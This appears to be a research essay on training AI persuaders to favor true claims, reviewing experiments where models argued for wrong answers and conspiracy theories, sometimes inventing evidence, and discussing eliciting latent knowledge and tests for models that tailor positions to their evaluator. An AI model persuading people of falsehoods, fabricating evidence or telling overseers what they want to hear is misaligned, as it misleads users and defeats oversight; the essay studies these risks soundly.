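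The third experiment tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Some participants talked to a model that had been right on all four earlier questions, others to one that had been wrong on all four. On the last question, both models argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the wrong answer.

| Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser with a perfect record | Adviser that had always been wrong |
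|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Jones and colleagues found no sign that people who got no feedback relied less on an adviser that had misled them four times. Ordinary listeners are therefore unlikely to push a persuader toward honesty by ignoring it when it lies, because they rarely learn that it lied. When people did get feedback, the adviser's good record made its next falsehood more persuasive. A truth-conditioned persuader would earn such a record, so its mistakes, and any lies someone instructed it to tell, could mislead more people than the same words from an unfamiliar source. Testers should include listeners who have already had several accurate conversations with the model.

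### How the measure changes the answer

The size of a truth advantage also depends on how researchers measure it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer a ten-question quiz correctly while a persuader chatted with them. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Another 180 people took the quiz without a persuader and got 70.2% of the questions right.

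Their figures for Claude support three different conclusions. The last row is arithmetic on the published averages.

| What to count | Claude argues for the right answer | Claude argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched Claude's | 88.6% | 45.7% | +42.9 points |
| Change in accuracy, compared with people who worked alone | 12.2 points up | 15.1 points down | −2.9 points |
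| That change as a share of the answers that could have changed | 41% | 22% | +19 points |

The first count makes truth look far more persuasive than it was, because most people would have given the right answer anyway. Counting the change in accuracy removes that error and is closest to the signed-shift reward. However, it makes falsehood look more persuasive, because 70.2% of answers were right to begin with and only 29.8% were wrong, which left more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. The last count adjusts for this by using the share of answers that could have changed. In a follow-up on a partly different set of questions, DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for a wrong one, or 34% and 23% of the answers that could have changed.

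The quiz results on learning are more hopeful than those of Jones and colleagues. Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. Claude's overall success rate was 72.6% before a person had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite its arguments, and 60.5% afterward. As in the advice experiments, the people who noticed something wrong were those who already knew the answer.

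### Arguing for and against conspiracies

Testing people who start out unsure avoids the problem of unequal room to move. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (earlier titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

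The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction that the model argued for.

| Model | Instruction about evidence | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its refusals trained away | May invent it | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent it | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | 17.1 | 23.2 |
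| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When models could invent evidence, the truth had no consistent advantage. But the two sides differed in how far they moved people, which averages don't show. In the experiment with the modified GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the false theory, compared with 7% when the model argued for it. Small shifts were more common when the model argued for the theory.

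The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by about 60% and barely changed the effect of arguing against them. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose by roughly 7.7 points, or 64% of the standard effect. Rough arithmetic suggests that weaker arguments caused a little over half of the total reduction, although Costello and colleagues attribute more of it to the model's failure to comply. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers recruited its participants separately from those who talked to the unconstrained model.

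To keep refusals from distorting the comparison, they also estimated which conversations against a theory would have gone ahead if the model had been asked to argue for it instead. Among those matched conversations, the true side was ahead by 3.1 points, a barely significant difference. A designer testing a trained persuader could use the same method.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models. Although its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence, it attempted to argue for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A capable model can therefore have a strong disposition toward the truth on such topics, though these results don't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if someone overcame that disposition.

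A later correction could also reverse the persuasion, though a pill seller would not arrange one. In the experiment with the modified GPT-4o, participants whom the model had argued toward a conspiracy then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, and their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mostly because they differed in what listeners knew and what the persuader was free to say. The conspiracy experiments required participants to be unsure, and the people who discussed their least confident answers with GPT-4.5 were unsure too, so neither group could easily reject a false argument. People who were sure of a right answer resisted more. When researchers barred the model from inventing evidence, even unsure listeners moved less toward falsehoods, because the model had less evidence to offer.

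The size of the truth advantage also depends on which outcome is measured. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When models argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly post in its favor fell by 23.9 points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, even though both had moved private belief further in that direction. An evaluator would find a large truth advantage by measuring only willingness to post, but none by measuring only belief.

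Another explanation is that models argue better for whatever they already think. In nearly all these experiments, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked directly. The debates by Carro and colleagues fit this explanation, since models were more persuasive when they argued for their own position. But in direct comparisons, judges tended to rate arguments against the model's position higher in quality, so the advantage did not come from better writing.

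The human advisers allow a partial test because Jones and colleagues knew what each adviser had believed. Advisers who argued against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Those who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time. Advisers therefore did worst when defending a false answer that they also thought was false. But those who argued for the truth did about as well whether they had first got the question wrong (57%) or right (55%), so truth seems to help even when the adviser doesn't believe it.

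It is not yet known whether language models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth or when they argue for their own opinions. If they are more persuasive for their own opinions, a truth-conditioned persuader will do worst on claims where the label is right and the model is wrong, which are also the claims where people most need the label. A designer can check for this by reporting truth advantage separately for claims the model got wrong before persuasion training.

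### Whether persuasion is one skill

The pessimistic view is that persuasion is a single skill, so training someone to argue well for the truth also trains them to lie well. This view rests on three premises. Persuasion depends on abilities that work for any claim, such as working out why a listener disagrees and answering with confidence. Rewarding a model for persuading people of true claims strengthens those abilities. Nothing in the reward removes them when someone later asks the model to defend a falsehood. If all three premises hold, the training also makes the model more useful to a pill seller who makes false claims.

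There is fair evidence for the first premise. In the quiz, Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than people did, and this was the only one of five features of its writing that reliably accounted for part of its lead over them. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for models that flattered the participant, after controlling for whether the model was arguing for the truth. A model can flatter people or sound certain whether or not the facts support it. Both findings are correlations, though, and DeepSeek used even more words of certainty than Claude without being more persuasive overall.

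The second premise is plausible but untested. A reward for any shift toward a true conclusion also rewards flattery that produces one, as the Old Bailey prosecutor's habits suggest. The closest evidence comes from training or selecting models to argue both sides. The "sneaky" role in the mathematics experiments shared its weights with the helpful one, and Khan and colleagues found that selecting single advisers for persuasiveness helped the wrong side more. But both experiments directly rewarded or selected arguments for falsehoods, which a truth-conditioned reward never does if its labels are right.

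The third premise depends on how the trainer handles false claims. If the training never includes them, nothing teaches the model to argue for them badly. If it does, the signed-shift rule rewards the model for refusing or switching sides, which makes it less willing to argue for false claims but no less able to. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had trained the GPT-4o used in the first conspiracy experiment not to refuse, and the model's arguments were still persuasive.

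A counterargument is that people are persuaded mostly by good evidence, and that true claims have more of it. *Just the Facts* supports the first point. In its first experiment, conversations with GPT-4 lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points, and by 11.6 when the model had to inform people instead of persuading them. When the model used stories and appeals to empathy instead of evidence and reasoning, the drop was 3.8 points. If a model trained to persuade mostly learns to find and present relevant evidence, the training should help it much more with true claims than with false ones.

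This reply depends on the model using real evidence. *Just the Facts* tested only arguments against conspiracies, so it cannot show that evidence favors the truth when the other side can invent its own. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that it does not, since unconstrained models presented false evidence and moved people about as far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, but their model was arguing about politics, where both sides have real evidence. A model arguing that antibiotics cure colds may have only invented evidence to use.

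True facts can also support false conclusions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the example of someone who arrives late and mentions a freeway accident that did not cause the delay. In the conspiracy experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories, by 10.7 and 11.5 points for the two versions of GPT-4o that could invent evidence and by 5.1 points for the one that could not. Getting better at choosing relevant facts would also help a model mislead people this way.

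The two views therefore imply different effects for the fabrication penalty that Wei and colleagues used in their courtroom. If persuasion depends mostly on evidence, a persuader trained with both truth labels and a fabrication penalty should gain much less on false claims than one trained with labels alone, because it would have practiced finding real evidence. If persuasion is one skill, the two persuaders should gain about equally once a tester allows them to invent evidence. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The most informative result would be how far each persuader moves people toward false claims when it is allowed to invent evidence, because a pill seller would certainly allow it.

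## Claims that have no label

Testers can measure how a chatbot treats falsehoods when the claims are already labeled true or false. But people will also ask about claims that have no label because the evidence is mixed, the event has not happened yet, or no fact-checker has looked at them. How the chatbot handles these claims depends on the general rule it learned from the labeled ones, and several rules would have earned it the same reward.

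### Four rules that fit the same training

At least four rules are possible:

- The own-judgment rule is to argue for whatever the model itself judges true.
- The labeler rule is to argue for whatever the people who label claims would mark true.
- The consensus rule is to argue for whatever sounds like the accepted view.
- The assigned-side rule is to argue hard for whichever side someone hands the model.

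A model can follow a rule without being able to state it. Each rule describes a pattern of behavior that the training could have reinforced.

The rules lead to different behavior on claims like these four. Studies disagree about whether vitamin D supplements prevent colds. In October, nobody knows whether the flu season will peak before January. In the mid-1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued, correctly, that a bacterium caused most of them and that antibiotics could cure them. (The hypothetical chatbot in this case is trained on the medical writing of the time.) Finally, a pill seller asks the chatbot to tell customers that his new pill cures colds. The claim is false, but no fact-checker has examined it.

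| Rule | Vitamin D prevents colds (disputed) | Flu will peak before January (unresolved) | Antibiotics cure most ulcers, 1985 (true minority view) | The new pill cures colds (false, assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | Argues for the side it finds likelier | Argues for its own forecast | Argues for it, if it weighs the evidence itself | Refuses or argues against it |
| Labelers' view | Argues for the side it expects checkers to pick | Argues for the forecast checkers would make | Argues against it | Argues against it, unless the seller's paperwork would fool a checker |
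| Apparent consensus | Argues for the side that sounds more official | Repeats the usual forecast | Argues against it | Argues against it, unless the seller words it like medical guidance |
| Assigned side | Argues for the side the user wants | Argues for the side the user wants | Argues for the side the user wants | Argues for it |

How hard the model pushes is a separate matter that depends on the reward formula, not on which of these rules it learned.

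The own-judgment rule can be worse for the public than the labeler rule. Under the labeler rule, a model argues for what careful checkers would say, so it is predictable and its mistakes are ones that people already make. A model that follows its own judgment can correct those mistakes, but it can also spread its own mistakes to everyone it talks to. The labeler rule does the most harm on claims that checkers would get wrong, such as the one about ulcers.

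### Why the reward cannot pick one

This example again has 1,000 labeled claims, a signed-shift reward and a persuader that can move any audience by 0.4. This time the trainer also tells the model which side to take, but the model may switch sides. In this example, the model's own judgment of the truth is always correct. The table gives the total reward for four sets of training data.

| Rule | All labels right, all assigned sides true | 50 labels repeat a mistaken consensus | 50 true claims sound unorthodox, labels right | Half the assigned sides false, labels right |
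|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 400 | 360 | 400 | 400 |
| Labelers' view | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Apparent consensus | 400 | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Assigned side | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The trainer can reduce the reward for following two of the rules by choosing the data. Assigning false sides removes the reward for obeying every assignment, and including true claims that sound odd lowers the reward for following apparent consensus. In practice, few such claims have labels, because fact-checkers and exam writers mostly label settled claims.

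Whatever the training data, a model never loses reward by arguing for what the labelers would say, because the labels set the reward. Arguing for what it judges true can at best earn the same reward, and earns less whenever a label is wrong. A trainer therefore cannot tell from the reward which of the two the model is doing.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, had met the same ambiguity in a different setting. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system runs the vault's defenses. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a planned sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video ends with the diamond in place.

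A plan could also end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a convincing fake, and the video would look the same. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Information that a model uses but does not output is called latent knowledge, and in this case it is about something the trainers cannot observe.

One remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on simple plans, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully about complicated ones. But two different kinds of reporter would answer every question about the simple plans correctly. A "direct translator" puts the information in the predictor's calculations into words, while a "human simulator" answers with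 what a person watching the video would believe. When the thief leaves a fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

A persuader that follows its own judgment corresponds to the direct translator, and one that follows the labelers' view corresponds to the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that the translator and the simulator do equally well in training if people never make mistakes, but that any mistake favors the simulator, which copies it. They do not think it is obvious which one training would produce.

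Better labels would not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone who knows how the trick works label the video, or giving people AI assistants to help them understand it. In each case, they describe a reporter that passes the training by simulating a better-informed person. Likewise, if specialists replace hurried fact-checkers, fewer labels will be wrong, and a persuader that follows the labelers will be wrong less often, but it will still repeat the specialists' mistakes.

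ARC then invited other people to propose solutions, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One family of proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI system with some task, since honest answers should carry more useful information. ARC objected that a reporter could give false answers and still pass information to the second system through its choice of words. ARC found a possible failure for each family it discussed. However, it looks for any conceivable case in which a method breaks, so these objections do not show that the proposals would usually fail.

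The analogy is limited because ARC's problem covers only questions with a clear answer that the model knows, such as where the diamond is. A model may know nothing about vitamin D beyond the conflicting studies, and then it has no hidden answer to report. Honest advice would be that the evidence is mixed, and a reward for moving belief toward one side gives the model little practice in saying so.

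### What the theorems add

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a diagram of causes and effects, and separate the variables an evaluator can observe from those it cannot. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, training does not determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to see.

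Their theorems apply to models that earn the highest possible reward under all training conditions. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every such model predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator's judgments. This second result assumes that the training method does not favor one equally capable model over another, and it does not estimate how likely such a model is.

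In real training, networks learn some behaviors more easily than others, but it is unclear which rule this would favor. If a model already represents a fact, stating it might be the simplest behavior to learn, as Christiano and colleagues thought plausible. But language models are first trained to predict what people write, so they should also easily learn to predict a fact-checker's verdict.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give whatever the model considers most probable. They prove that a model with enough ability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful. A model that lacks either can give honest answers that are false, so a persuader that honestly follows a mistaken judgment will mislead people. Their definition also ignores degrees of confidence. A model that gives the flu season a 51% chance of peaking before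 January counts as honest if it says without qualification that the season will peak before then.

The paper contains no experiments, and it assumes that the model and its trainers divide the world into the same variables. Its main result covers only training that depends on a model's behavior. Researchers could in principle use methods that examine the model's internal calculations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that others try this.

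### A model rewarded for its readers' forecasts

The most relevant experiment on transfer comes from Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for how accurate its readers' forecasts were, then tested it in fields where it had not trained.

They began with trivia questions that had known answers, such as which classic book features a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples. For each question, they asked the model for a paragraph on the topic, and a reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the right answer (the logarithmic scoring rule). The reward is −0.11 if the paragraph leaves the reader 90% sure of *Treasure Island*, −0.69 at 50%, and −2.30 at 10%. As with the Brier formula,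 the model does best when it leaves the reader as confident as the model has reason to be.

Before this training, the model needed a way to express doubt. The researchers sampled several paragraphs per topic from the original model and had a commercial model merge them into one summary, which stated each claim with confidence that matched how often it appeared. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. They then trained the model to imitate these summaries. During reinforcement learning, two smaller models stood in for the reader. One picked out the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other assigned probabilities to them.

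For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 2 by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer, with no reward for expressing doubt. The table shows how often readers' top answer was right and the calibration error, which is the average gap between readers' confidence in that answer and how often it was right. For biographies, the researchers checked each factual claim. A language model simulated the reader in every row except the second.

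| Test | Accuracy, rewarded for correct answers | Accuracy, rewarded for readers' forecasts | Calibration error, rewarded for correct answers | Calibration error, rewarded for readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 63.3% | 64.7% | 36.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 40.4 points | 11.6 points |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 43.9 points | 21.3 points |
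| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 62.0 points | 34.2 points |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 60.1 points | 26.6 points |

The model had trained only on trivia, but the benefit carried over to science, medicine and biography. It was weaker on subjects further from trivia. Calibration error was about twice as large on science questions as on trivia, and about three times as large on biomedical questions, where the model knew much less and did not lower its confidence enough.

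The reward explains only part of the transfer. Imitating the summaries first reduced the error to 31.3 points on science questions, 38.9 on biomedical questions and 30.1 on biographies. Reinforcement learning then reduced it by another 10.0, 4.7 and 3.5 points, respectively. In biographies, about nine-tenths of the advantage over the comparison model came from learning to express doubt before the model was rewarded for readers' forecasts.

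Part of the gain in accuracy on biographies may also be superficial. Band and colleagues attribute some of it to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In one biography, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, though he was born in South Africa.

In the experiment, unlike in the proposal, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew. Readers had no starting belief to change and no reason to resist, so the model learned to inform them and did not need to persuade them. The results also cannot distinguish the own-judgment, labeler and consensus rules. Every test question had a known answer, and the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia, so a model following any of the three rules would usually have said the same thing. The results do show that a reward for accurate belief in one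 subject can teach a habit that works in others, at least when the right answer is on record.

### Transfer between kinds of truth-seeking

A blog post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, is less encouraging about unsettled questions. Its example is a chatbot in 1543 that has learned almost everything from church texts. Asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun, the chatbot honestly answers no, because that is what it believes. The post calls a model "truth-seeking" only if it can reason its way out of such a belief. Without this ability, a persuader that follows its own judgment on ulcers in 1985 would sincerely argue that stress and acid were to blame, just as it would if it followed the labelers.

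The post identifies seven ways in which models fail to seek the truth, including repeating common wisdom, avoiding conclusions that might offend, and holding inconsistent beliefs. The researchers found promising measures for six of them, then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. In about half of the tests outside the training conditions, training did not help the model or made it worse. None of the training set-ups in this comparison improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Only two combinations transferred significantly, and both used training and test questions from the same domain.

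The researchers also trained a model directly on event forecasts, using the Brier score as its reward. It became significantly better at matching its confidence to reality and at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Outside forecasting, the main gain was that it became less inclined to choose acceptable answers over accurate ones. Separately, the researchers varied the instructions given to about ten models. Instructions that made the models better at forecasting did not tend to make them better at predicting academic reviews.

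In one kind of training that did carry over widely, the researchers listed the considerations people had raised about a question and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. The model lost no reward for raising others or reaching a different conclusion. It improved greatly on other subjects and measures, apparently because it learned to reason for longer, although its judgment did not obviously get better. This reward needs no truth label, so a trainer could use it for disputed claims, where a persuader should at least mention the evidence on both sides. But following it with training on Brier scores worked poorly, so a trainer could not assume that the two rewards would work well together.

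The post describes its results as preliminary, several of its measures rely on language models as judges, and its models had no audience to persuade. The post's results fit with those of Band and colleagues if their models carried over a way of expressing confidence, which is useful for any factual question, rather than a general concern for the truth. Bad habits may transfer more easily, since the Old Bailey prosecutors invented evidence in tasks they had never trained on.

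### Whether there is a judgment to follow

The own-judgment rule assumes that the model has a judgment about unlabeled claims. Carro and colleagues offer some evidence on this, because they checked whether each model held a steady view before running their debates. They reworded 300 questions and kept only the 145 on which none of the four models changed its answer.

A question was discarded if any one of the four models was inconsistent on it, and this removed more than half of the questions. If the models had been inconsistent independently and equally often, each would have changed its answer on only about one question in six. On the remaining questions, the models also showed stable priorities. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

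However, consistency does not show whose judgment a model is following, because a model that always predicts what its trainers would approve of is just as consistent as one that follows its own view. The researchers call their method of measuring belief relatively weak.

The models' greater success when arguing for their own positions is also ambiguous. The judge was a single language model, and it tended to reach the same verdict on a question regardless of who argued or how. In the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. The judge had probably learned from much the same kind of text as the debaters. If it already shared their views, they would have won more often when defending them, even if believing a position did not improve their arguments.

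Models' internal activity provides more direct evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to recognize correct answers in prompts without that name. The probes still recognized correct answers to a significant extent when "Bob" appeared and the model's own answers were wrong. Probes trained on easy examples alone were only slightly worse on hard ones.

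A model can therefore represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, so a persuader sometimes has an internal judgment to follow. But the researchers planted these errors in models that could otherwise answer correctly. On a question like vitamin D, no one can check whether a probe tracks the truth, and a probe trained on labels might only predict what labelers would say.

### Tests that separate the rules

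A useful test needs claims for which the rules predict different results, and the table shows what each rule predicts. In every row except the last, the trainer lets the model choose its side.

| Test | Own judgment | Labelers' view | Apparent consensus | Assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from a field left out of training | True side | True side | Usually the true side | No prediction |
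| Forecasts on which model and checkers disagree | Model's forecast | Checkers' forecast | The usual forecast | No prediction |
| Claims that checkers are known to mislabel | True side | False side | Whichever sounds accepted | No prediction |
| False claims worded like official guidance | True side | True side | False side | No prediction |
| False claims assigned by a user | Refuses or switches | Refuses or switches | Refuses or switches | False side |

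The simplest test is to leave a whole field out of training, for example by training on history, physics and law and then testing on medicine. If the persuader does badly, it has learned facts or habits specific to the training subjects. If it does well, the trainer still does not know which rule it learned, because three of the rules predict success wherever the labels are right. Band and colleagues ran tests of this kind.

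Forecasts are more informative because their labels do not depend on anyone's present opinion. Before an event, the trainer could collect probabilities from checkers and an untrained copy of the model, and keep only the claims where the two are on opposite sides of 0.5. The side the persuader argues for then shows whose view it follows, even before the event happens. The outcome shows whether that view was right. If the model is right in 60% of the disagreements, the trainer needs about 195 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss.

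The model's judgment may well be less accurate than a human crowd's. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, eight models had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27 on forecasting questions, where lower is better. The human crowd scored 0.15, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. On questions like those, a persuader that argued for the crowd's forecasts would have left its listeners better informed than one that argued for its own.

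Claims with wrong labels most clearly separate the own-judgment rule from the labeler rule. A trainer could ask hurried checkers to label many claims, ask careful experts to recheck them, and train only on the claims whose labels the experts confirm. The trainer would then test the persuader on the claims the hurried checkers got wrong. This matches the conditions of the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, in which the evaluator is always right in training and sometimes wrong outside it. A persuader that argues for the hurried checkers' wrong labels has learned to predict those labels.

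The trainer should keep only the test claims that an untrained copy of the model answers correctly, however the question is worded. Otherwise, a persuader may argue for a falsehood because the model already got that claim wrong before training. The trainer should also keep the wrong labels out of the training data, because rewarding the model for agreeing with them would teach it the rule the test is meant to detect.

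A proposal from ARC's contest suggests a variation. In it, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until the screen goes up between two video frames and no viewer can notice. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer at that point, while a direct translator would go on reporting the theft. For a persuader, the trainer could write a series of false statistical claims, each with a slightly better hidden error, and record where checkers begin to miss the error. A persuader that follows the checkers should change sides at the same point, while one that follows its own judgment should change sides only when it misses the error too.

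The trainer can also vary who the model is told will check its answer. If the model argues against the new pill when told that doctors will review its answer, but for the pill when told that the seller's colleagues will, it is adjusting its position to suit the evaluator. Models in the debates run by Carro and colleagues tended to adopt the judge's side, which suggests that this could happen easily. A model that doesn't change sides may still have learned its original labelers' preferences and be ignoring the description, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.
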